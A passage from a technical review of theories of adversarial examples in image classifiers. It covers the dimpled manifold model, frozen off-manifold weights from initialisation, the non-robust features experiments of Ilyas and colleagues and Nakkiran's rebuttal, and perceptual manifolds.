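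Robust networks are a partial exception. Suppose the boundary is a distance ε from the data, and an attack moves each image 2ε off the manifold, well past the boundary. Adversarial training on these images makes the data manifold thicker. The new boundary has to pass beyond the displaced images, so the dimples become about 2ε deeper. Shamir and colleagues use this to explain why adversarial training is harder and lowers accuracy, since deeper dimples need sharper turns and the boundary may miss small clusters.

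Deeper dimples also change the direction of the gradient. For example, a point might have a margin of 2 that changes by 1 per unit along the sheet and by 10 per unit of height. The on-manifold part is then about 10% as long as the whole gradient. If adversarial training reduces the slope with height to 2, the dimple deepens from 0.2 to 1, and the on-manifold part grows to 45% of the gradient's length. The nearest boundary along the sheet is still 2 away. According to the revised paper, the larger on-manifold part is why a large step along a robust network's gradient makes an image look more like the target class. Kim and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples for robust networks stay closer to an estimated manifold is consistent with this. But the off-manifold part is still larger in this example, so a robust network's gradient would mix recognisable features with artefacts.

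Paiton and colleagues measured flatter boundaries in robust networks, which is harder to reconcile with deeper dimples because those should have sharper turns. In ordinary networks, the boundary near an image curved away from it on average, whereas a dimple should curve around it. However, that average covers every direction, and the model predicts dimples only along the manifold. Measuring curvature only in on-manifold directions would be a fairer test.

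The model also predicts too few adversarial directions. It has one off-manifold direction for each pair of classes, so an image in a ten-class dataset has nine. Paiton and colleagues found nearby boundaries in up to 50 perpendicular directions, so the boundaries must also bend off the manifold, in ways the metal sheet doesn't capture.

The dimpled manifold model also differs from the feature theory on what a network learns from adversarial training. In the feature theory, a robust network relies on different features from an ordinary one, while in the dimpled manifold model both learn much the same boundary, with deeper dimples in the robust one. If the dimpled manifold model is right, a robust network's clearer gradient explanations are not evidence that it has learned more about pandas. The on-manifold part of the gradient was already present in the ordinary network, but obscured by a much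 larger response to height off the manifold.

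## Networks trained on data confined to a subspace: directions left over from initialisation

In the dimpled manifold model, training creates a steep slope off the data manifold because the slope makes the data easier to fit. The network may instead have started with a random slope there that training never changed.

The idea builds on Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's codimension argument that many directions lead off the manifold and the training data don't constrain the classifier along any of them. Suppose the data lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet, and the training points form a grid dense enough that balls of radius 1 around them cover the sheet. If the codimension is 500, their formula implies that these balls cover at most 0.6% of the tube of radius 1 around the sheet. A network could classify every point in the balls correctly and still give arbitrary outputs in the rest of the tube.

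Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks to separate two concentric circles in a plane, then added input coordinates that were zero for every data point. The networks became steadily easier to attack as the number of coordinates grew. But a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, classified almost all of the same altered points correctly. Extra directions therefore make a classifier vulnerable only if its score varies along them.

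### Why part of each weight vector never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, showed how that variation can arise. Their network has d inputs and m hidden ReLU units, and its score is

N(x) = u₁·σ(w₁·x) + … + uₘ·σ(wₘ·x),

where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The sign of the score gives the class. The entries of each weight vector wᵢ start as random numbers with variance 1/d. The output weights uᵢ are 1/√m or −1/√m, and training leaves them alone. All the data lie in a flat subspace through the origin with codimension ℓ.

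Take one training example x with label y, which is 1 or −1. If hidden unit i is active, meaning that wᵢ·x is positive, the gradient of the loss L with respect to wᵢ is

L′(y·N(x)) · y · uᵢ · x.

If the unit is inactive, the gradient is zero. Everything in front of the final x is a single number, so a step of gradient descent adds a multiple of x to wᵢ. After any number of steps on r training inputs,

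wᵢ = (initial wᵢ) + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cᵣxᵣ

for some numbers c₁ to cᵣ. Every training input lies in the subspace, so their weighted sum does too. Now split wᵢ into a part inside the subspace and a part ŵᵢ at right angles to it. Training changes only the part inside, and ŵᵢ keeps its random initial value.

This is undetectable from the data, because ŵᵢ·x is zero for every natural input. In the flat-sheet example, the weight of 10 on height could be left over from initialisation.

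He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, proved that training leaves the same part of the first layer unchanged in ReLU networks of any depth. In an MNIST network with 98.14% accuracy, they also altered the first-layer weights along the direction in which the digits vary least. The network's output for an image of a 2 changed only when they also moved the image along that direction.

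These results assume plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, which can move the weights in directions outside the subspace unless the subspace lines up with the input coordinates.

### How close the boundary is

The gradient of the score with respect to the input is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active units, so its off-manifold part is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ. Each of these vectors has ℓ random entries' worth of length, with a variance of 1/(md) per entry. If k units are active, the sum has a length of about √(kℓ/(md)). Melamed and colleagues proved that it is at least

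√(kℓ / (2md))

with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16).

For example, suppose that inputs of MNIST's size, with d = 784, lie in a subspace of 32 dimensions, so ℓ is 752. If half of the units are active, the off-manifold gradient has a length of about 0.69, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.49. For an input with a score of 1, a step of about 1/0.69, or 1.4, perpendicular to the subspace should bring the score to zero. An input whose entries are around 1 has a length of about 28, so the step is only about 5% of the input's length. In a wide network, a step this short switches few units on or off, so the gradient hardly changes.

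A steep gradient doesn't guarantee that the score reaches zero, so Melamed and colleagues proved a second theorem. It gives a change z that flips the sign of the score, with

‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current answer. The direction of z is the same for every input, apart from its sign, so one fixed pattern of noise can fool the network on all natural data. The theorem holds with a probability of at least 1 − 5(m·exp(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d), and it requires

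ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) · ln(m²d).

With 784 inputs, that allows only three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues attribute this restriction to their method of proof. The bound is also loose at this size. If a quarter of the units are active and oppose the answer, a score of 1 gives a bound of 46, which exceeds the input's length. So the gradient estimate is a better guide here than the second theorem.

Even so, the mechanism gives a proven case of a direction that a network uses but that is not predictive. Moving an input along the frozen weights changes the score, but every natural input has the value zero along them. The direction is also a random pattern in which a person would almost certainly see only static, so it is an artefact in the strict sense. Removing the frozen component ŵᵢ from every weight vector would not change the network's output on natural data, so a gradient explanation that omits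 it loses nothing the network has learned.

### Smaller initial weights, weight decay and longer training

If the off-manifold gradient comes from the initial weights, starting with smaller weights should shrink it. In the example, dividing them by ten would lengthen the step from 1.4 to 14, half the length of the input, provided the score still reached 1. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, should also help. It multiplies ŵᵢ by 1 − ηλ at every training step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty, and no training example counteracts the shrinkage. With ηλ = 0.0001, a tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 training steps.

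Melamed and colleagues tried both remedies on seven points along a line in a plane and on 25 points on a plane in three-dimensional space. With the usual settings, the decision boundary passed close to the data. Either remedy moved the boundary much further from the data in the off-manifold direction. A five-layer network behaved similarly.

They then trained three-layer networks on two larger datasets with 784-dimensional inputs. One consisted of random points on a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace, and the other of MNIST digits projected onto the 32 directions in which they vary most. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made the networks harder to fool with unrestricted attacks and with attacks that had to leave the subspace, but made almost no difference to attacks confined to it. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because there is no obvious reason why a slope created by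 training would depend so selectively on the initial weights.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* argues that initial noise is nevertheless not the main cause of off-manifold attacks. The loss in these experiments never reaches zero, so with endless training the weights inside the subspace keep growing until ŵᵢ, which stays the same, is negligible by comparison. In the example above, raising the score from 1 to 10 would put the boundary ten times further away.

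Melamed and colleagues estimated that training practically stops once the lowest score among the training points reaches about (ln d)². For d = 784, that score is 44, which would put the boundary in the example 64 away, more than twice the length of the input. Their experiments on the line and the plane stopped at a margin of 0.3 or less. The mechanism therefore matters most when training is short or the input has very many dimensions.

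The 2024 paper also reports simulations in which smaller initial weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly. But its data differ in that they form clusters, each with its own fixed random offset outside the shared subspace. Training can change the weights along these offsets, and the paper's off-manifold attack moves inputs along the sum of the offsets, each with a plus or minus sign set by its cluster's class.

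A new point has the same offset as the rest of its cluster, so its value along this direction helps to identify its class, although the paper treats those weights as extra biases that carry none of the underlying signal. An interpretability tool that discarded everything outside the shared subspace would therefore remove information about a point's class from this network, whereas it would remove only noise from Melamed and colleagues' network.

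### Would the attack fool a second network?

Two networks with independent initial weights have independent frozen parts. In 752 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√752, or 0.036. An attack that lowers the first network's score by 1 would change the second network's score by only about 0.036, and would be as likely to raise it as to lower it. Perturbations made purely of initialisation noise should therefore almost never transfer.

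Real attacks often transfer between networks, as Szegedy's group found in 2013, possibly because networks learn shared features. Initialisation noise can't explain those attacks, though it could make up part of a perturbation that also contains a component shared between networks.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) came close to testing the prediction in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. They trained 30 copies of each of three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with different initial weights for each copy. For each image, they divided the length of the average gradient across the copies by the length of the variation around it. The ratio averaged between 0.44 and 0.59, depending on the classifier and dataset.

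That corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.15 to 0.25 between the gradients of two copies. Unrelated directions in CIFAR-10's input space would have a cosine of about 0.02, so the gradients were mostly different but partly aligned. The measurements used whole gradients, so they don't show how much of the agreement lay along the data manifold.

Woerl and colleagues also trained copies that shared their initial weights and differed only in the random choices during training, such as the order of the images. The ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, which corresponds to a rise in cosine from about 0.3 to 0.4. If frozen first-layer weights dominated the gradients, the gradients of copies with the same initial weights should have been much more similar, unless their later layers combined those weights very differently. Most of the variation in these networks therefore seems to come from training.

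Averaging across networks removes much of this variation, whatever its source. Averaging the gradients of 30 networks cuts the noise by a factor of about 5.5. Woerl and colleagues found that feature visualisations made with 20 networks were often cleaner and showed more complete features than those made with one.

More recent work on attacks also supports a split between shared and network-specific parts. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, attribute poor transfer to off-manifold components specific to the attacked network, and report that suppressing these components improves transfer. This agrees with the prediction, but the components could also come from sources other than the initial weights.

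### Data near a subspace or on a curved manifold

Real images don't lie exactly in a small flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variation in CIFAR-10, which leaves 5% spread over the other 2,856. Even slight variation along a direction lets training change the weights in that direction from their initial values.

Off-manifold weights may still change very slowly when the data vary only slightly outside the subspace. In linear networks, He and colleagues studied data with a small spread σ outside the subspace, consisting of noise unrelated to the labels. Learning the off-manifold weights took time proportional to 1/σ², as in Haldar and colleagues' theory. In CIFAR-10, the average variance is about 250 times smaller along the remaining 2,856 directions than along the first 216. By the same rule, learning there would take about 250 times as long,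 and longer still along the directions with the least variation. A network could easily finish training with much of its random initialisation intact.

Longer training doesn't necessarily remove the problem. He and colleagues showed that, with N training examples, the best-fitting off-manifold weights have a size of at most 1/(σ√N), up to a constant. For σ = 0.01, this is about 10 with 100 examples and 0.1 with a million. With too little data, training replaces the initial noise with weights that fit chance patterns in the sample, as in Tanay and Griffin's account of overfitting. The direction is an artefact in either case, because variation along it is unrelated to the class. In the data that *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* considers, by contrast, the low-variance directions help to separate the classes, so a network that trained for long enough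 would learn a real difference between them.

Curvature undermines the derivation in a different way. Each weight vector still changes by a weighted sum of training inputs, but inputs from a curved manifold can together span the whole space. On a circle centred on the origin, for instance, the direction perpendicular to the circle at any point is the direction from the origin to that point. A training step on the point adds a multiple of it to the weight vectors of the active units, which changes them along that direction. Training can therefore change weights along a direction that points off the manifold at a given image. Melamed and colleagues leave open when nearby off-manifold adversarial examples must exist for curved manifolds.

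They also leave convolutional networks for future work, and the argument does not carry over directly. A convolutional filter applies the same few weights to small patches all over an image, so each training step adds a weighted sum of patches to the filter. A 3 by 3 pixel filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and patches from ordinary photographs vary in all 27 directions, so no part of the filter has to stay at its initial value.

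## Training on adversarial images with wrong labels: do the perturbations carry class information?

A network should learn nothing about natural images from an attack built only from another network's initialisation noise, because natural images do not vary along the frozen weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested ordinary attacks by training new networks on adversarial images with the wrong labels. Those networks classified many unaltered images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained some information about the classes.

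### Useful features and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over natural images. This means that high values of f tend to go with one class and low values with the other. The feature is γ-robustly useful if the relationship survives the worst permitted change δ to each image:

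E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps classify natural images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

Such features can make a classifier more accurate. Suppose cats and dogs differ in two independent measurements, both following bell curves. The first, u, averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, z, averages 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each measurement alone identifies 84% of the animals, while the best classifier, which uses the score u + 100z, identifies 92%. But lowering z by 0.02 moves an average cat's score from 2 to 0, the decision boundary. If the classifier used only u, then u would have to fall by 1 to reach the boundary.

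Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this example. They trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. A change of 0.02 in z is small by the attacker's measure but large compared with how much z varies in the data.

### The experiment

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In the random scheme, every class is equally likely to be the target. In the fixed scheme, the target is always the next class in the list, so every CIFAR-10 cat has the target "deer".
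3. Attack the network to make it assign the image to the target class, while limiting the Euclidean length of the change (0.5 for CIFAR-10).
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

Under the fixed scheme, every label in the training set looks wrong to a person. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on unaltered images, along with two replications. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) also used handwritten digits and pictures of clothing in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*.

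| Experiment | Trained on the original data | Random scheme | Fixed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, nine groups of ImageNet classes | 96.6% | 87.9% | 64.4% |
| Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Kumano and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | – | 77.1% | 42.8% |
| Kumano and colleagues, MNIST | – | 92.9% | 38.4% |
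| Kumano and colleagues, FashionMNIST | – | 54.8% | 25.1% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on the ten-class datasets. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups are dogs. Unless the researchers rebalanced the test images, a network that always predicted "dog" would be right 58% of the time.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the random scheme to five sets of small medical and biological images and reports that useful non-robust features are widespread in them too.

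### Why the fixed scheme is the harder test

Under the random scheme, robust features can still leak information about the label. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can shift by only 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, but the attack shifts it towards the target, which creates an average correlation of 0.1. A new network could learn from this correlation and then classify clean images by the robust feature. Gabriel Goh showed that such leakage does happen, though it accounts for only a small amount of accuracy.

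The fixed scheme rules out that explanation. Cats are now labelled "dog", and the attack lowers the value of the cat feature only from 1 to 0.9, so the feature is strongly associated with the wrong class. A network that relies on it will label clean cats as dogs. Any above-chance accuracy on clean images must therefore come from patterns that the attack reversed, and these patterns must outweigh everything visible in the picture.

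The same thing happens with the two measurements u and z. An attack of length 0.03 lowers an average cat's z from 0.01 to −0.02, and the cat gets the label "dog". Dogs undergo the opposite change. The best linear classifier for the relabelled animals uses the score −u + 200z, with positive scores meaning "cat". It has learned z correctly, and still classifies about 67% of unaltered animals correctly even though u has the wrong sign. If z had been zero for every natural animal, the 200z term would be zero too, and the classifier would get most unaltered animals wrong.

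This makes the experiment more informative than the formal definition. In the flat-sheet example, the score x + 10z agrees with x on all natural data, so it counts as a useful feature, although height predicts nothing. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, identified this flaw. For a linear score with weights a, he showed that the usefulness left after an attack of length ε is

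E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖ / (standard deviation of the score).

With data points at x = 2 and x = −2, this gives 1 − 5ε for x + 10z and 1 − 0.5ε for x alone. The first reaches zero at ε = 0.2, so x + 10z meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, but only because it mixes a robust, predictive direction with a useless one. An attack on x + 10z reverses only the useless part. A linear classifier trained on the relabelled points could do no better than chance on clean points, so features of this kind cannot explain the accuracy in the fixed scheme.

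### Shared features as a cause of transfer

If two networks learn some of the same non-robust features, a change that reverses those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation of transfer by training five network designs on the fixed-scheme images, all made by attacking a ResNet-50. The designs that learned the most from these images were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the explanation, though five designs is a small sample.

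Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier evidence that networks agree with each other could also have reflected a bias shared by the networks' training methods. Such a bias would not explain why the perturbations help networks classify clean images.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a different attack gives the opposite result. He treats the gradient as the sum of an on-manifold "feature" part and an off-manifold "random" part peculiar to the attacked network. The feature part might, for example, add a blue tint that makes a picture of a dog slightly more like a picture of a plane, since planes usually appear against the sky. An ordinary attack follows both parts, so he designed one that should follow mainly the random part.

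He trained ten more networks, f₁ to f₁₀, with the same design but different initial weights. The attack on the original network f then minimises

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, original class).

The first term makes f predict the target class, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the original class. Any change that would make all the networks predict the target class raises the second term, so the attack has to find a weakness that only f has.

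Nakkiran then repeated the fixed scheme on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of attack. The table also gives accuracy on "shifted" labels, where "deer" counts as the correct answer for a cat, as in the training set. All the attacks fooled the original network at least 98.6% of the time.

| Attack | Also fools a newly trained network | New network's accuracy, true labels | New network's accuracy, shifted labels |
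|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8/255 per pixel value | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per pixel value | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean length 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean length 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His adversarial examples almost never transfer to other networks. A network trained on them learns to match the visible object to the wrong label, as a person would, so it labels pictures of cats "deer".

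These numbers overstate the case slightly. The second term removes shared features of the target class, but it also rewards any change that makes the other networks more confident of the original class. The attack may therefore add non-robust features of cats to pictures labelled "deer", which would push the new network further towards the shifted labels. As a control, Crawford and colleagues combined Nakkiran's attack with the random scheme, where the original class has almost no relation to the label. Accuracy on clean images was 11.3%, close to guessing, so the perturbations seem to contain almost no information about the target class.

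The attack separates what the networks share from what is peculiar to one of them. Nakkiran interprets the shared part as on-manifold and the peculiar part as off-manifold, but the attack doesn't measure the data manifold. A real pattern in the data could lie in a direction along which natural images barely vary.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They had noted in a footnote to the original paper that other causes are possible, and cited Nakkiran's construction there. They claimed that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the vulnerability, so fixing every flaw specific to one network would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, because the perturbations that don't transfer to other networks are also the ones that networks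 learn nothing from.

Their reply also states that networks trained under the fixed scheme learn the non-robust features in preference to the visible ones. Whether they do depends on the attack. For the ordinary attack with a per-pixel limit, Nakkiran found higher accuracy on the shifted labels than on the true ones.

Nakkiran's second example has no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, failed on nearly all test images after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The failure is overfitting of the kind Tanay and Griffin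 described, in a deep network instead of a linear classifier.

### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks rely on shared features. They trained four extra copies of the attacked network and averaged their outputs. For each adversarial example, they measured how far the perturbation moved this average output, then divided by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score of 1 means the perturbation moved the average output as far as the typical difference between, for example, real cats and real deer. A score near 0 means the output hardly moved, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an "adversarial bug".

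The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that scored below 0.1. The middle column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Limit per pixel value | Ordinary network | Sharpness-aware training | Robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
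| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Small changes often exploit a weakness in one network, while larger ones almost always affect the others too. A high score could reflect either a real feature or an artefact of the design that all five networks share, so low scores are more informative than high ones.

Random transformations also affect the two kinds of example differently. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images, as they had the training images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's attack kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original class. Jittering the image during feature visualisation may therefore remove many artefacts like those from Nakkiran's attack while leaving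 the predictive but unrecognisable patterns in place.

Sharpness-aware training made bugs rarer but did not make the shared features harder to reverse. When an attack followed the other networks' gradients, the change needed to fool the network had an average Euclidean length of 0.38, the same as with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised this length to 1.61.

The changes in the original experiment probably went well past the nearest boundary. Ilyas and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.5 and ran the attack for 100 steps, while Paiton and colleagues found that a change of 0.25 was enough to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly all images. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it leaves open how much class information is in the shortest changes, which are the ones most of the geometric theories are about.

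### Removing the non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, modifying other images until a robust network produced the same internal values for them as for the original training images. The modified images should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. An ordinary network trained on these images classified 48.2% of test images correctly under attacks of length 0.25, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original images.

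Much of that robustness disappears under stronger attacks. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on such images scored 2.0% under the 8/255 limit, while the robust network used to make them scored 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks still relied on shared features, so the network seems to have learned non-robust features through ordinary training, even from images made to exclude them. The data influence the vulnerability, but the features a network learns also depend on how it is trained.

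### Why the changes can teach a new network

Kumano and colleagues provided the first proof that learning from adversarial changes can work. They studied a network with one hidden layer, trained for a very long time on N images that are nearly at right angles to each other. An earlier theorem shows that the answer such a network gives for a new image z is the sign of

F(z) = λ₁y₁(x₁·z) + … + λ_N y_N(x_N·z),

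with positive weights λ. Each training image votes for its own class in proportion to its similarity to z. The gradient of F is the sum of the terms λₖyₖxₖ, so an attack of length ε towards the target t adds

η = ε · t · (λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λ_N y_N x_N) / ‖λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λ_N y_N x_N‖.

The perturbation is a weighted sum of all the training images, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. It contains the information the network used to tell the classes apart, though it may look like noise.

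When a new network trains on the altered images, its score is the sum of two terms. The first comes from the original images and their wrong labels, and the second is a positive multiple of F(z), which gives the first network's answer. When the labels are random, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel. For a test image weakly similar to many training images, the first term grows no faster than d/N, where d is the number of input dimensions and N is the number of training images, while the second grows like d/√N. With enough images the second term dominates, except on test images that closely resemble a few particular training images.

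The proof requires much smaller perturbations than real attacks use. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), also by Kumano and colleagues, removes that restriction and allows any data distribution, but it requires an extremely wide hidden layer. Its guarantee that the two networks agree covers only inputs where certain approximations to their scores are large enough and have the same sign.

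They also added adversarial changes to random noise instead of photographs, so the images had no visible content. When the attack limited the Euclidean size of the changes, networks trained on this noise correctly classified 28% of real MNIST digits and 30% of FashionMNIST images, but only 10% of CIFAR-10 images, which is chance level.

Such a success can mean little on its own. In one artificial dataset from the 2024 study of nearly perpendicular images, the original inputs were random noise with random labels, so the first network could only memorise them. A second network, trained on other noise with adversarial changes computed from the first, matched the random labels on up to 99% of the original inputs, so the changes had carried what the first network memorised. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can recover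 the target labels even from one-step changes computed from almost untrained networks. The experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is good evidence because its final test used fresh natural images, where memorised training examples and the quirks of random weights would not help.

### The dimpled manifold account

Shamir and colleagues explain the result geometrically, without mentioning features. In their example, all natural images lie on a flat sheet at height 0, with cats and bowls of guacamole scattered across it. The first network's boundary passes a distance e below the cats and e above the guacamole, and the network classifies anything above the boundary as "cat". The attack moves each cat down to −2e, where it gets the label "guacamole", and each guacamole up to 2e, where it gets the label "cat".

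In their account, the second network's boundary first moves to the displaced images, then bends back until it is a distance e from each of them. It ends up at height −e beneath the cats and height e above the guacamole, where the first network's boundary was. The second network therefore classifies clean images, which are at height 0, correctly.

But other boundaries fit the relabelled images just as well:

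| Boundary height at the cats | Boundary height at the guacamole | Distance to the training images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| −e | e | e | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 2e | chance |
| e | −e | 3e | 0% |

All three boundaries give every training image its new label. The flat boundary is simpler than the bent one in the first row and twice as far from the training images, but clean images lie exactly on it. The account is therefore incomplete without a reason for the boundary to bend the right way.

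In the model, boundaries normally move close to the sheet because both classes are at the same height and push the boundary in opposite directions. This explanation is weak here because height alone separates the labels after the attack. On a curved manifold, "up" could point in different directions at different images, which might rule out a flat boundary, but Shamir and colleagues don't work this out.

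Two results also count against the account. It doesn't depend on whether the altered images would fool other networks, so a new network should learn as well from Nakkiran's images as from ordinary adversarial images, but it doesn't. The account also doesn't explain how networks learn from altered noise on MNIST, where the training inputs are nowhere near the digits. It would have the reason it lacks if natural images varied slightly in height according to their class, but height would then be a non-robust feature.

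### Predictive directions that people cannot recognise

The fixed scheme shows that some adversarial directions are predictive without being recognisable. The changes are nearly invisible and people still see the original class, yet they help a network classify new images. This result concerns many changes taken together and doesn't identify which part of any one change is predictive.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a real feature should help with more than one kind of training. They made CIFAR-10 images containing mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways: with labels, by matching altered versions of the same image, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They measured how well each network's internal values supported classification, relative to those of networks trained on natural images.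 In the worst of the four cases, networks trained on the non-robust images scored 0.307, while networks trained on images containing mainly robust features scored 0.791. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the networks shared a design.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. Their results show limits to how widely networks share these features, but the features still predict an image's class. A faint pattern that barely affects the picture is of little use to a network learning to fill in patches, even if the pattern predicts the class.

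A predictive pattern can also mislead a network without any attacker, because a feature that is useful on average over the data can still indicate the wrong class for some images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods that force explanations to look natural hide patterns that the network uses and that predict the class. They conclude that as long as a network relies on such patterns, no explanation can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people, so the problem has to be fixed during training.

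### What the geometric theories have to change

The experiment shows that some of the weights are predictive, but this does not require changing the linearity hypothesis, because small contributions add up whether the weights are predictive or accidental. Ilyas and colleagues consider linearity an incomplete explanation, because some successful attacks leave the region where the network is nearly linear, and less linear networks have not proved more robust. Concentration of measure is also compatible with the result, since it does not specify what an adversarial direction contains.

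Boundary tilting is consistent with this result only if we drop the hypothesis that overfitting explains the adversarial examples of deep networks in general. If the boundary tilted because it fit accidents of its training sample, training on the resulting perturbations would not help a network classify new images. Tanay and Griffin already allowed that a boundary can tilt because tilting improves accuracy, and the classifier with the score u + 100z is an example. Their overfitting hypothesis still fits Nakkiran's black and white images.

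This evidence supports Haldar and colleagues' claim that directions with little variation can carry class information. But an attack on an ordinary network can add enough of that information to images to train another network, so the first network must have learned a useful part of it. Haldar and colleagues held that ordinary training largely fails to learn it.

The dimpled manifold model needs the largest change to explain this result. If adversarial changes were strictly perpendicular to the manifold of natural images, they would contain nothing that helps classify those images. Kilcher's amendment is the simplest. It proposes that natural images vary slightly along the steep directions, in a way that depends on their class. If so, an interpretability tool that removed everything outside an estimated manifold could remove some of what the network had learned.

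## Perceptual manifolds: what feature visualisation finds when it starts from noise

Most of the attacks described so far start from a natural image and look for a nearby input that the network misclassifies. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise instead, to find out what else a network would label as a cat. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that it assigns to the class with a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9. Unlike the data manifold, which contains only natural images, the perceptual manifold for "cat" includes images that look like static.

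The perceptual manifold hypothesis is that networks have adversarial examples because each class's manifold spreads through so much of the input space that every image lies close to it. The concentration-of-measure theorems provide a similar argument for any classifier, but this hypothesis is about the class regions of particular trained networks, and researchers can sample and measure those regions.

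### Sampling by gradient ascent

To get one sample, Salvatore and colleagues draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 1. They then repeat two operations until the class probability passes the threshold:

1. Move the image a small step along the gradient of log p, where p is the network's probability for the class.
2. Reset any pixel value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.

This is feature visualisation without regularisation, meaning that no penalty, transformation or other constraint favours natural-looking images. It also differs from common practice in two ways. The search stops as soon as the network is confident, so the samples stay fairly close to the starting noise. The search also raises the probability of the class, whereas *Feature Visualization* recommends raising the class's score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The easiest way to raise a probability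 is often to lower the other classes' scores, so a "cat" sample may consist partly of evidence against dogs and trucks.

### Two measures of dimension

The first measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions of variation:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

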